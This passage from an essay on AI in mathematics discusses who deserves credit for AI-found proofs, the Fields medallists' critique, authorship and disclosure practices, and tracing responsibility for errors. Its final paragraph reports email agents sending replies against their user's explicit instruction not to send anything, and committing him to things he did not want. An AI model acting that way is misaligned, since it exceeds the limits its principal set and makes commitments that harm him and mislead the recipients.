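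The best objection concerns the model's failures. Someone who lists a thousand possible combinations for a safe has not discovered the right one, even if it is on the list, until they find out which one works. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, but these totals don't show how well the model could tell its good proofs from its bad ones before anything else checked them. If it could do this well, it has a strong claim to the discovery; otherwise, Lean and the mathematicians who checked the work made part of it.

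The spanning-tree paper is good evidence that an AI can have the main idea behind an important result. Anyone who uses "discoverer" to mean only that should accept that an AI can be one. Giere would not, because he ties knowing to people who can be aware that they know, and no theorem will show whether a model is aware of anything.

### If the goal is understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and his co-signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

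Solving a problem is a useful proxy for understanding as long as the two go together. When a mathematician solved a problem after ten years of work, other mathematicians could be fairly sure that at least one person now understood something new, and that the attempt had produced ideas that would help elsewhere. They can't assume either when a model produces a proof after three hours of computing. On this view, the model has taken part in solving the problem, but the work of understanding may not have started.

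A body called the Human Mathematics Association went further after the October release. 金融界 reports that the association called publishing more than 700 documents at once a display of power and not an academic presentation, said that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

The mathematician András Juhász shares much of this concern but reaches a different conclusion. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whoever makes the discoveries.

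Juhász's position seems stronger where people study what the AI has found. Khanna and his co-authors simplified and clarified their algorithm, so readers got an explanation as well as an answer. An algorithm can also be useful to people who don't understand it, as the navigators' nomogram was. But the medallists' worry is partly about incentives. If companies and journals reward whoever finds the solution first, fewer people may find it worthwhile to spend a year working out what it means.

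Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to change what their field rewards. They describe an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first, and expect it to decline. They would judge mathematicians more by their understanding and judgement. Universities would rely less on lists of papers when hiring and pay more attention to talks, discussions and oral examinations. This change would be an effect through technology, in Salomon and Perkins's sense. It would also bring back the test of unaided performance, since someone giving a talk has to answer questions on the spot.

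### Whose name goes on the paper?

Before AI, the people named on a mathematics paper had usually come up with the ideas, checked them and understood them, and they would correct the paper if it turned out to be wrong. AI has separated these roles, and mathematicians now disagree about which of them authorship should indicate.

*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports three approaches to authorship. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The declaration appeared before the great wave of results that autumn. In June, Sloman (2026) described it in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* as a set of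 proposed rules to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics.

Naming Claude shows readers where the ideas came from, but Claude, unlike a company, can't take responsibility for withdrawing a paper. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws what it can't repair, and OpenAI did withdraw three manuscripts within a day. But readers can't tell from a company's name whether anyone there understood the proof. Naming only people gives readers someone to question, but sometimes credits those people with ideas they didn't have.

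Khanna and his co-authors avoided most of these problems by signing the paper themselves and stating that the main ideas came from AI. Readers can therefore tell who is accountable for the result and what proposed it. This works only if authors are honest and give enough detail. Quanta Magazine reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. But a short disclosure can cover anything from correcting the grammar to finding the proof.

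Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures of AI use. In his own essay, he discloses that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, to remind him of words when he knew the meaning but couldn't recall the word, and to help with the bibliography, but did all the writing himself. Readers can then see that the examples and references deserve a second look and that the opinions are Kretschmer's own, which they couldn't have learned from a disclosure that said only "I used AI".

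*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) treats disclosure as part of reporting one's methods. For a week in September, De Bie checked every new paper in two areas of mathematics for a statement about AI, and he planned to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report how they had worked. A disclosure gives colleagues something definite to ask about, though, like a methods section in chemistry, it can't prove that someone has described their methods truthfully.

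### Function and responsibility

Hutchins's approach is well suited to finding out what an AI did. A researcher could follow the wrong sign from the line where it first appeared, through the argument it spoiled, to the two manuscripts that relied on a related construction. The same trace would show which parts Lean had checked and which person first noticed the mistake. When an AI-assisted analysis misleads people, Granata similarly recommends asking whether the fault lay in the data, the prompt or a review that skipped an independent check, so that nobody simply blames the machine or excuses the people involved.

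A trace like this is useful evidence about who should answer for a mistake, but it isn't enough to decide the question. The Navy's rules make a ship's captain responsible, even for bearings the captain never saw. If the Navy held the bearing-takers responsible instead, every number would still travel from the telescope to the chart in the same way, and Hutchins's description would be just as accurate. Whether such a rule is fair depends on who could have known about the danger, who had the power to stop the ship and who could put things right afterwards. The activity theorists' complaint that the method leaves out motives also matters here, because people judge a careless mistake differently from a deliberate one.

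Norman had this problem on a small scale when he set up AI agents to handle his email. He told them to sort and summarise his messages and draft replies, but not to send anything. They sent the replies anyway, and in some of them agreed to things he didn't want to do. Friends told him the messages didn't sound like him, and he shut the agents down. The people who received those promises could learn from a trace that the agents had written them and sent them against his instructions, but not whether Norman had to keep his word.
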